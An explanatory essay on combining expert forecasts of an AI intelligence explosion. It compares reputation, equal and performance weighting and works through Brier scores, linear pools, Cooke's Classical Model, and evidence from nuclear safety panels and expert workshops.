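# Weighting expert forecasts of an intelligence explosion: reputation, equal weights and measured performance

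## The question and three ways to combine expert opinion

Experts on artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI systems that automate AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in which AI makes years of progress in AI development in months or less. They also disagree about when one might happen. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Six weeks earlier, the futurist Ramez Naam had argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that no explosion was imminent.

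A regulator who has to act on such forecasts needs a single probability, or at least a single distribution over dates. There has never been an intelligence explosion, so the regulator can't use past frequency as a guide, and has to decide long before anyone knows the outcome. The regulator therefore has to choose how much weight to give each expert's opinion.

There are three common rules for combining expert opinions. Reputation weighting gives more influence to experts with more citations, seniority or fame. An organiser who invites only eminent people applies this rule implicitly. Equal weighting gives every expert the same influence. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who score well on seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or soon will. It makes sense only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the target question,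 which is the one the regulator cares about.

### What the experts disagree about

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition of this process is implicit in Good's argument. Recursive self-improvement is this feedback loop, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Ord uses the term even for loops in which humans still do nearly all the work and for loops whose gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

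A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. A probability distribution, such as "10% by 2028, 50% by 2034, 15% never", is more useful than a single year, such as "2034".

Small differences in wording can change the answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as the compression of years of progress into months. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and gave them a different definition, in which AI develops better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and can continue for decades without compressing years of progress into months. A researcher might therefore reasonably expect an explosion under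 the second definition but not the first.

Even with the wording fixed, "will there be an intelligence explosion by 2030?" combines three questions: whether AI will automate AI research, when it will do so, and whether progress would then accelerate. On the first, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, including research. On the third, Narayanan argues in a separate post that automating tasks, faster progress and an intelligence explosion are different things. He expects that people would still do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks, and that this work would limit the pace.

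An example shows why it matters to ask the questions separately. Suppose an engineer gives automation by 2030 a 20% chance, and an explosion a 50% chance if automation comes. An economist gives 80% and 12.5%. Multiplying each pair gives both experts a 10% chance of an explosion. Now suppose that a company fully automates its research in 2028, leaving enough time for an explosion before the deadline. The engineer should move to about 50% and the economist to about 12.5%. A survey that had collected only the two 10% figures would have missed this disagreement.

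Existing data cannot yet settle whether progress would accelerate. After full automation, better AI means more research labour, but new ideas also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these effects with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They use estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On those values, and with no other bottleneck, the first doubling of software quality would take about 4.5 months, and each later one about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

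That dramatic result depends on an uncertain number. Two of the three 90% intervals for *r* extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency. Its point estimates, 3.45 and 1.07, are both high enough for an explosion, but the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Because the evidence is so uncertain, the regulator has to rely on people's judgement and needs some way to tell good judgement from bad.

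### Calibration, informativeness and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. In a simple version, given by Höltgen (2026) in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, the probabilities someone stated for a set of events should add up to the number of events that occurred. A stricter and more common version applies the test separately to each stated probability, so about 70% of the events someone called 70% likely should happen. For quantities and dates, an expert usually gives a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and a calibrated expert's ranges contain it nine times out of ten. Roger Cooke, who devised the best-known system of performance weighting, calls calibration "statistical accuracy".

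Calibration alone does not show skill. If three in ten AI companies miss their announced release dates, someone who says "30%" about every company is perfectly calibrated but has told us nothing about which ones will be late. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can guarantee long-run calibration by following a mechanical procedure, whatever the outcomes.

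Informativeness is how narrow a forecaster's distributions are, whether or not they are right. A range of 2027 to 2150 for some AI milestone may well contain the true date, but it gives little help to anyone planning for the next five years. Narrow distributions are useful only if the forecaster is also well calibrated, since anyone can give a narrow range that misses the true date.

Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to what happened. For a numerical estimate, one can measure the distance between the expert's median and the true value. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

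Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the score with a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and scores 0. Another says 50% every day and scores 0.5² = 0.25. This forecaster is also calibrated, since it rains on half the days. If a third forecaster says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, the score is 0.25² = 0.0625, a quarter of the second forecaster's. Yet the third forecaster is not calibrated, because it rains on every one of the 75% days.

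The Brier score splits exactly into two parts, one for miscalibration and one for failing to separate wet days from dry ones. The 75%/25% forecaster is penalized only for miscalibration, which an analyst with a long enough record could correct by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Relabelling can't help the forecaster who says 50% every day, because that forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones.

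Another advantage of the Brier score is that it gives experts no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose an expert believes an event is 70% likely. Here is the penalty she should expect for three possible answers.

- Say 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- Say 50%: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25
- Say 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

With the squared gap, the expert expects the smallest penalty when she reports her true belief, whatever that belief is. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other answer beats the honest one on average, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. If the analyst used the gap without squaring it, the same expert would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting her true belief of 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would benefit from exaggerating. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists both the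 Brier score and the logarithmic score as strictly proper. Counting how often someone was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, since 51% and 99% earn the same score.

Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Even an expert can't expect to score better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses, while a mediocre forecaster can score 0.05 on easy questions.

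### Pooling the forecasts

Once the weights are set, there is still a choice about what to average. The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. If expert *i* has distribution *f*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pool is

*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

For a yes-or-no question, the linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, traces the method back at least to Stone in 1961. The pool's mean is the weighted average of the experts' means, but its variance is larger than the weighted average of their variances whenever their means differ, because the disagreement adds uncertainty.

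The median, the middle answer when the experts' answers are sorted, is even simpler. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that it is less sensitive to outliers. If the highest of nine experts moves from 60% to 99%, the median doesn't change. This limits the influence of a crank, but also of a lone expert whose warning is right.

A third method averages quantiles. The analyst takes every expert's 5% point and averages those, then does the same for the 50% and 95% points. It looks harmless, and people often do it without noticing that they have made a choice. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, show what can go wrong. One expert's 90% range for some quantity is [0, 1] and another's is [10, 11]. Average the endpoints and the combined 90% range is [5, 6]. Each expert gives that range at most a 5% chance,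 so the method has produced near-certainty about something both of them think almost impossible. An equally weighted linear pool puts nearly half its probability around each expert's range and at most 5% between 1 and 10. (Even here, the median of the pool lies somewhere in the empty middle, which is a good reason to publish the whole distribution.)

The same thing happens less starkly with bell curves. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines one expert's curve, centred on 1, with another's, centred on 3. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging the quantiles gives a single peak that moves from 1 to 3 as weight shifts to the second expert.

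In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their equally weighted linear pool was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from the median of the equally weighted pool.

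If every expert is well calibrated, the linear pool gives a distribution that is too wide, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows mathematically. The main argument for averaging quantiles instead is that it gives a narrower distribution, a point *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) credits to Lichtendahl and colleagues. But when the experts are overconfident, the linear pool's extra width is a useful correction, and averaging quantiles preserves their overconfidence. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that, under its assumptions, averaging quantiles comes closer to good calibration than the linear pool but still falls short.

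The linear pool seems the better choice for an intelligence explosion. One camp expects the event within a few years and another expects it much later or never, so averaging quantiles could concentrate probability on years that neither camp favours. An expert who gives "never" a 15% chance also has no date by which the event is 95% likely, so there is no 95% quantile to average. The linear pool can still include that expert's forecast.

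### Four experts and one date

Suppose four experts give the probability of an intelligence explosion by some fixed date. A says 60%, B 40%, C 10% and D 5%. A is famous, B is well known, and C and D are obscure. The table shows the linear pool under four sets of weights, all invented for illustration.

| Weighting | A (60%) | B (40%) | C (10%) | D (5%) | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
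| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 28.75% |
| Reputation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 45.5% |
| Performance, if C and D scored best | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 15% |
| Performance, if A and B scored best | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 41.75% |

The reputation result, for example, is 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 45.5. (The plain median would be 25%, halfway between B and C.) The forecasts are the same throughout the table, but the answer under reputation weights is three times the answer under the first set of performance weights. A regulator who had decided to act at 30% would act under the reputation weights but not under those performance weights. The weights matter this much only because the experts are so far apart. If all four forecasts had been between 25% and 30%, the pooled forecast would have stayed in that range whatever the weights.

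Performance weighting can give a low or a high estimate of the risk, depending on which experts forecast best. It gives 15% with the original track records, but 41.75% in the last row, where the track records are changed so that A and B did best on the seed questions. The second figure is close to the reputation figure because the better-known experts are now also the better forecasters. An analyst who fixes the seed questions and the scoring rule before seeing any scores does not know whether the weights will raise or lower the result.

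## How Cooke's Classical Model scores and weights experts

The Classical Model is Roger Cooke's system of performance weighting. He and his colleagues developed it at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in the 1980s, for engineers who had to estimate the risk of accidents that had rarely or never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had faced the same problem in 1975, when it documented the expert judgements behind a study of reactor safety. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the experts disagreed widely, which raised the question of how to check and combine their judgements. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against known answers in 1988, and Cooke set out the full method in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The name "classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing, from which Cooke borrowed the calibration score.

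In the 2021 interview *Building on Foundations*, Cooke counts the nuclear safety studies of the 1990s among his method's most important applications. Willy Aspinall used the method to advise on the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and later to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Researchers working for the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much food-borne disease different foods cause. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for work on the social cost of carbon.

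### Four conditions for accepting the result

Cooke doesn't derive the method from the axioms of probability, which do not tell anyone how to combine experts. He starts instead from four conditions that a method should meet if people who disagree are to accept its result. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, list them:

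- Accountability: reviewers can inspect all the data and tools, and can reproduce the results.
- Empirical control: the analyst checks the experts' numbers against reality.
- Neutrality: the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the results.
- Fairness: nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

The experts agree in advance to accept the result as the group's answer, though they can keep their own beliefs. Anyone who later rejects it has to show which condition the analyst broke or propose a better set of conditions.

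Reputation weighting breaks the fairness condition because it ranks experts before they have answered anything. Equal weighting is fair in this sense, but an analyst who only averages the answers has no empirical control over them. Cooke calls the conditions necessary but not sufficient, and a scoring method other than the Classical Model could also meet them. Accountability is also limited in practice, because the nuclear studies published the experts' names and reasoning but not who had given which answer.

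### The calibration score

The analyst begins by finding seed questions, ideally about the same kind of quantity as the target question. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of a panel meeting in November 2019 to forecast the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. The percentages for 2015 to 2018 would be good seeds if they will first appear in a report due out in December. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable. According to Colson and Cooke, the 1988 study found that experts answered these no better than other people, and that their scores did not predict how well they would do in their own field. Cooke's book recommended eight to ten seeds, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

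For every question, seed or target, each expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their distribution. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, a 45% chance for each of the middle two and a 5% chance for the highest. If an expert is calibrated and there are 20 seeds, the bins should contain about one, nine, nine and one of the true values.

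The analyst counts how many true values actually fell in each bin and measures the mismatch. With *N* seeds, *s*ᵢ for the share of true values in bin *i* and *p*ᵢ for the share the expert predicted, the statistic is

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

It is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. For a calibrated expert answering independent questions, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The analyst can therefore calculate the probability that a calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. This probability, called a p-value, is the expert's calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The score is unreliable when seeds are correlated, because one piece of bad luck can then affect several answers.

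Suppose three experts, E, F and G, each answer 20 seeds. E's bin counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, a perfect match, so the statistic is 0 and the calibration score is 1. F's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. The statistic is

40 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 1.78

and the calibration score is about 0.62. A calibrated expert would do this badly or worse 62% of the time, so F's record gives little reason for doubt. G's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, which means that half the true values fell outside ranges that G thought had a 90% chance of containing them. The statistic is about 20.4 and the score is about 0.00014.

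Experts like G are common. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with 322 experts and found that only 87 scored above 0.05 and about a third scored below 0.0001. All of them were established specialists answering questions from their own fields.

### Informativeness and the final weights

The analyst measures informativeness by comparing the expert's distribution with a flat one, which spreads its probability evenly over a background range. The background range covers every expert's percentiles and, for a seed, the true value, with an extra 10% added at each end. (If the answers differ by several orders of magnitude, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale.) If bin *i* takes up a share *r*ᵢ of the range, the informativeness score for one question is

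Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seeds. For a percentage, where the range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets about 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15, so halving the width has roughly doubled the score. True values play no part in this formula except in helping to set the range.

The informativeness score depends on more than the width of an expert's range. Hanea and Nane point out that the answers 15, 17 and 75 score practically the same as 40, 50 and 60, because the first set puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel. One expert's extreme answer widens the background range and raises everyone else's score, so informativeness scores from different studies aren't comparable.

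The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and rescales the remaining products to add up to 1. The table adds invented informativeness scores for the three experts and uses a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 44.6% |
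| F | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 0.744 | 55.4% |
| G | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.4 | 0.0003 | 0 |

The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' forecasts for the target question in a linear pool. Suppose E, F and G give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80% that some milestone will occur before 2030. The pooled probability is 0.446 × 10% + 0.554 × 30%, or about 21%. Equal weighting would have given 40%.

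### Choosing the cut-off

Cooke's theory requires a cut-off above zero but does not determine its value. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) credits the statistician Simon French with the usual solution, which is to treat the pool as one more expert. The analyst calculates the pool's percentiles for the seeds, scores them like an expert's, and picks the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and informativeness. In the example, the analyst has three pools to try: all three experts, E and F, or E alone.

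This often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring pool with fixed weights gave all the weight to one expert. They also describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two experts received any weight. Those two experts' pool had a calibration score of 0.928. An equally weighted pool of all nine scored 0.044, and its 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

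Those figures are biased in favor of the performance-weighted pool, since the analysts chose it for its score on the same 13 seeds. A separate test is needed to show whether such weights also help on new questions. Some practitioners avoid relying on one or two experts. Aspinall prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice.

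An expert with no weight can still affect the result, because their percentiles help set the background range. In one ice-sheet study, according to Hanea and Nane, removing an expert with zero weight cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Cooke and his co-workers present this as a sign that such experts still contribute. It also shows how easily the score changes with so few seeds.

### Why calibration dominates informativeness

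Calibration scores in a panel usually differ by several orders of magnitude, while informativeness scores differ by a factor of about three, so calibration mostly determines the product of the two. To match E's product of 0.6, G would need an informativeness score above 4,000. The highest score Hanea and Nane found among 322 experts in older studies was 3.81.

Cooke designed the product this way so that an expert couldn't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges. Informativeness matters mainly when comparing experts who are reasonably well calibrated, such as E and F. F got more weight than E because F's distributions were twice as informative and the gap in calibration was small.

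### Why honesty pays only in the long run

The neutrality condition calls for a proper scoring rule, but the Classical Model's score is proper only when there are many seeds.

With a single seed, it can pay to exaggerate. Suppose an expert's honest percentiles are 30, 50 and 70, on a scale from 0 to 100, and she considers reporting 40, 50 and 60 instead. This would raise her informativeness from 0.55 to 1.15. On one seed, the calibration score is 0.66 if the true value lands in either of the middle bins and 0.11 if it lands in an outer one. She believes the honest range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If she spreads her probability evenly between her percentiles, the narrower range has a 45% chance. Her expected scores are:

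- Honest range: (0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.11) × 0.55 ≈ 0.33
- Narrower range: (0.45 × 0.66 + 0.55 × 0.11) × 1.15 ≈ 0.41

With 20 seeds, the same trick would leave about 11 true values outside her ranges, slightly worse than G's result. Her calibration score would be close to zero, and doubling her informativeness would not help. As the number of seeds grows, the calibration score for any false set of percentiles eventually falls close to zero, while the score for an honest set does not. This is why Cooke calls the rule "asymptotically" proper.

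Real studies, with 10 or 15 seeds, fall between the two cases, so the method meets the neutrality condition only approximately. Cooke says in the interview that experts could in theory manipulate their scores, but that this would be easy to spot. He says he and his colleagues have suspected only one expert in one panel of letting business interests shape his answers. Subtle exaggeration would be harder to detect than he suggests, especially since many experts are sincerely overconfident.

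### Why not weight by the probability given to the outcome?

A simpler scheme, called likelihood weighting, weights each expert in proportion to the probability they assigned to what happened. With several seed questions, the analyst multiplies these probabilities. This rewards overconfidence. For a yes-or-no event, it gives experts the same incentive to exaggerate as scoring them on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

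For a continuous quantity the problem is worse. If an expert believes the density *g*(*x*) but reports *f*(*x*), her expected reward is proportional to

∫ *f*(*x*) *g*(*x*) d*x*

She maximizes this by putting all her probability on the single value she thinks most likely, however unsure she is. Scoring her by the logarithm of the same density would remove the incentive, because the penalty for giving the true value a near-zero probability would then be enormous.

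Cooke and colleagues also tried likelihood weights on five real studies. In a study of groundwater, these weights gave 90% to an expert with a calibration score of 0.087 and 9% to one who scored 0.44. In a study of Amsterdam options traders, the likelihood-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.045, against 0.977 for equal weighting and 0.965 for the Classical Model. The Classical Model's higher score is weak evidence that it is better than likelihood weighting, since its weights were tuned to do well on calibration. Likelihood weights produced the pool with the highest likelihood in only two of the five studies, which is stronger evidence against them because likelihood is the measure they are based on.

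The Brier score has no such flaw, and an analyst could base weights on it. Cooke objects that a rule that rewards honesty may not reward quality. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), he imagines an expert who gives every toss of a coin a 50% chance of heads. Her Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or 100 times in 100, although the second result would be overwhelming evidence that she was wrong about the coin. A score calculated from all the outcomes together can detect this error.

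His other example is less convincing and doesn't settle which score is better for choosing experts. It compares a perfectly calibrated rain forecaster with a badly calibrated one whose forecasts are above 50% on every wet day and below 50% on every dry one. The second has the better Brier score, 0.0825 against 0.1675. Cooke pities anyone who relies on the second forecaster, but a user with a long enough record of these forecasts could correct them, as with the 75% and 25% forecasts in the earlier rain example.

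### Is a p-value a measure of quality?

Many statisticians would object to using a p-value as a grade. Researchers use a p-value to judge whether the data give enough evidence to reject a hypothesis, but it does not measure how far the hypothesis is from the truth. Suppose that 10% of true values fall below an expert's 5th percentile, 10% fall above the 95th, and the rest are split evenly around the median. With 10 seeds, this expert's calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible for that number of seeds. The same shares give 0.62 with 20 seeds, as they did for F, and 0.03 with 100 seeds. The expert is equally overconfident each time, and only the amount of evidence has changed, so analysts should compare calibration scores only after adjusting them to the same number of seeds.

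High scores are also partly luck. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and found that, given enough seeds, the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. With ten seeds, where the chi-square approximation is poor, the average was about 0.4. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts answer ten seeds with identical 90% ranges, but one gets four of the medians exactly right. That expert's calibration score is 0.39 and the other's is 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it.

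Cooke replies that he uses the p-value to measure how well the data support the claim that an expert's probabilities are accurate, not to test hypotheses in order to reject experts. He accepts that ten seeds can reveal only gross differences, but in his experience panels usually contain such differences. In the interview, he answers the complaint that he mixes incompatible schools of statistics by saying that combining experts is an engineering problem, and that "a bicycle obeys Newton's laws but doesn't follow from them".

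The reply works for G, whose score is thousands of times lower than the others'. It doesn't justify treating E's calibration as 1.6 times as good as F's, since two equally good experts could easily differ by that much. Hanea and Nane, who favour the method, say that analysts should not treat small differences between scores above 0.05 as meaningful, but the standard formula turns those differences into weights.

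Rongen and colleagues rescored 530 experts from 49 studies and found that 27% scored above 0.05 on the chi-square measure, but 62% did on the Cramér–von Mises test, which is less sensitive to overconfidence. They also tried a measure from *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) that avoids the chi-square approximation, but found that it rewards experts for making their ranges too wide. They recommend keeping the chi-square score as the default for now because it is sensitive to both overconfidence and underconfidence and doesn't require assuming the shape of an expert's distribution between the three stated percentiles.

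## Do citations and standing predict accuracy?

Performance weighting requires the analyst to find seed questions and the experts to answer them. Reputation is much easier to measure, since anyone can count citations or ask specialists to name people whose judgement they trust. If well-known experts also gave better forecasts, the analyst could weight by reputation and skip the seed questions. Researchers have tested whether they do, using nuclear safety panels, workshops for life scientists and a forecasting exercise for academics who study behaviour.

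### Citation weights on seven nuclear safety panels

In the 1990s the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission convened panels to estimate the consequences of a nuclear power plant accident. Different panels covered how radioactive material would spread through the air, settle on the ground, enter the food supply and harm people's health. The organisers chose experts for their publications, their experience of similar studies and recommendations from other specialists, so everyone on the panels already had a good reputation.

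In a 2008 comparison, Cooke and colleagues used seven panels whose seed questions had usable answers. They scored each panel's linear pool against those answers under citation weights, equal weights and the performance weights of the Classical Model.

Each expert's weight was proportional to the number of papers by other members of the panel that cited their work. A paper that cited several of the expert's works counted once, but a paper written by two other panel members counted twice. Self-citations, which usually outnumbered the rest, didn't count. The atmospheric dispersion panel, for example, had 62 citations. One expert received 40 of them and so had a weight of about 65%. Another received 18, three shared the remaining four, and three had none and therefore no weight.

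Counting citations among panel members avoids most confusion between scientists with the same name, but it measures standing among a handful of colleagues rather than fame. It also favours older scientists, who have had longer to publish. The analyst could count only recent citations, but would then have to justify the cut-off year.

The table gives each pool's calibration score. The scores depend on the number of seeds, so they can be compared only within a row.

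| Panel | Seeds | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Internal dosimetry (doses from material inside the body) | 55 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Soil and plants | 31 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 0.000004 |
| Farm animals | 8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Wet deposition (material washed out by rain) | 19 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
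| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.66 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 23 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Performance weights had the highest calibration score and the highest product of calibration and informativeness on every panel. On wet deposition, however, the citation-weighted pool was more informative, and its product was close to that of the performance-weighted pool, at 0.089 compared with 0.103. No set of weights produced an acceptable result on the soil and plants panel, which had only four members.

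Citation weights had a higher product of calibration and informativeness than equal weights on five of the seven panels. (The paper's text gives the count as four, but the scores in its table give five.) On calibration alone, citation weights scored higher on three panels, the same on two and lower on two. Five out of seven is weak evidence, because seven tosses of a fair coin would give at least five heads 23% of the time.

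Citation and equal weights can be compared fairly because neither used the seed questions. Performance weights had an advantage, because Cooke and colleagues scored them on the same seeds that had set them and, for each panel, reported whichever of two versions had the higher product. The gap between 0.39 and 0.002 on early health effects therefore exaggerates how much better performance weights would do on new questions. For a group of studies that included four of these panels, Cooke later set performance weights on half of the seeds and tested them on the other half. They beat equal weights in both halves for three panels (dispersion, internal dosimetry, and soil and plants, the last by a tiny margin) and lost in both halves for wet deposition. He did not test citation weights this way.

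### Who the citation weights favoured

The scores of individual experts show why the results varied so much. On the dispersion, dry deposition and farm animals panels, the most-cited expert had the best score. On dry deposition, only one of the eight experts was well calibrated, and that expert had 15 of the panel's 37 citations. Switching from equal weights to citation weights raised that expert's share from 12.5% to about 41%, and the pool's calibration score rose from 0.002 to 0.40.

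On the internal dosimetry panel, the most-cited expert had the worst calibration score, about 10⁻¹⁶, and the second most-cited had the best, 0.73. Weighting by citation counts alone would have given these two experts almost the same weight.

On the early health effects and wet deposition panels, no other panel member had cited the best-scoring expert. None of the seven experts on early health effects was well calibrated, and the best calibration score was below 0.0004. The equally weighted pool scored 0.09, because experts whose ranges miss different true values can cover more of them together. Weighting by citations gave three people 87% of the weight and lost most of that benefit.

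Cooke and colleagues also tried using citations to decide whom to invite. They removed the uncited experts from four panels and calculated the pools again:

- Early health effects, one expert removed: the calibration score fell from 0.39 to 0.02 under performance weights and from 0.09 to 0.03 under equal weights.
- Dispersion, three removed: performance weights gave the same score as before, but equal weights fell from 0.26 to 0.16.
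- Wet deposition, three removed: performance weights fell from 0.26 to 0.17, while equal weights rose from 0.003 to 0.05.
- Dry deposition, three removed: neither score changed.

The three uncited experts had the three worst calibration scores on the panel, yet removing them made the equally weighted pool worse. An expert who forecasts poorly alone can still improve a pool by disagreeing with the others, so even an accurate ranking of individuals would not be enough for an organiser to decide whom to leave out.

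Each panel has only four to eight people, so one person's citations can decide the outcome. The seven panels are too few to show whether citation weights generally outperform equal weights, but they do show that citation weights can fail badly and that the analyst can't detect this without asking seed questions.

### Peer ratings in six workshops

Citations are an indirect measure of reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts directly how good they thought their colleagues were. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, each with 13 to 25 people, and collected answers from 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. The participants ranged from recent graduates to people with 50 years' experience.

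After brief introductions at each workshop, the participants privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and one another to do on test questions about the subject of the meeting. An expert's status was the average rating from the others. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions whose correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. The group saw all the responses and discussed the differences, and then each person privately answered again.

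The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Status rose with years of experience in every workshop, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Publications and qualifications each had a statistically significant correlation with status in only two workshops. People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even in workshops where most of the participants had never met and had heard each person introduce themselves for only about a minute.

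Experts' status did little to predict their accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured each expert's error as the average distance between their best guesses and the true values, using a logarithmic scale so that one wild guess would not dominate. A negative correlation between status and error means that higher-status experts were more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts | Before discussion | After discussion |
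|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2. Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3. Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4. Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5. Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. But in groups this small, only correlations of at least 0.4 to 0.55 in size reach significance, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected in each workshop. Most of the correlations are negative, as they would be if reputation were slightly useful. Weighted by workshop size, they average about −0.18 in both rounds. Status would then account for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the participants' confidence in their ratings would suggest.

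Discussion helped much more, with the average error falling substantially in all six workshops after people had compared answers and clarified the questions. In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced participants improved the most, which is why the correlation there moved from 0.19 to −0.47. Perhaps they had relevant knowledge but had misread the questions at first.

In five of the six workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was at least about as accurate as the highest-status person's answer. In the other, the highest-status person was the second most accurate individual and slightly beat the average. The comparison favours the group because Burgman and colleagues used the individual's answers from before the discussion and the group's from after it.

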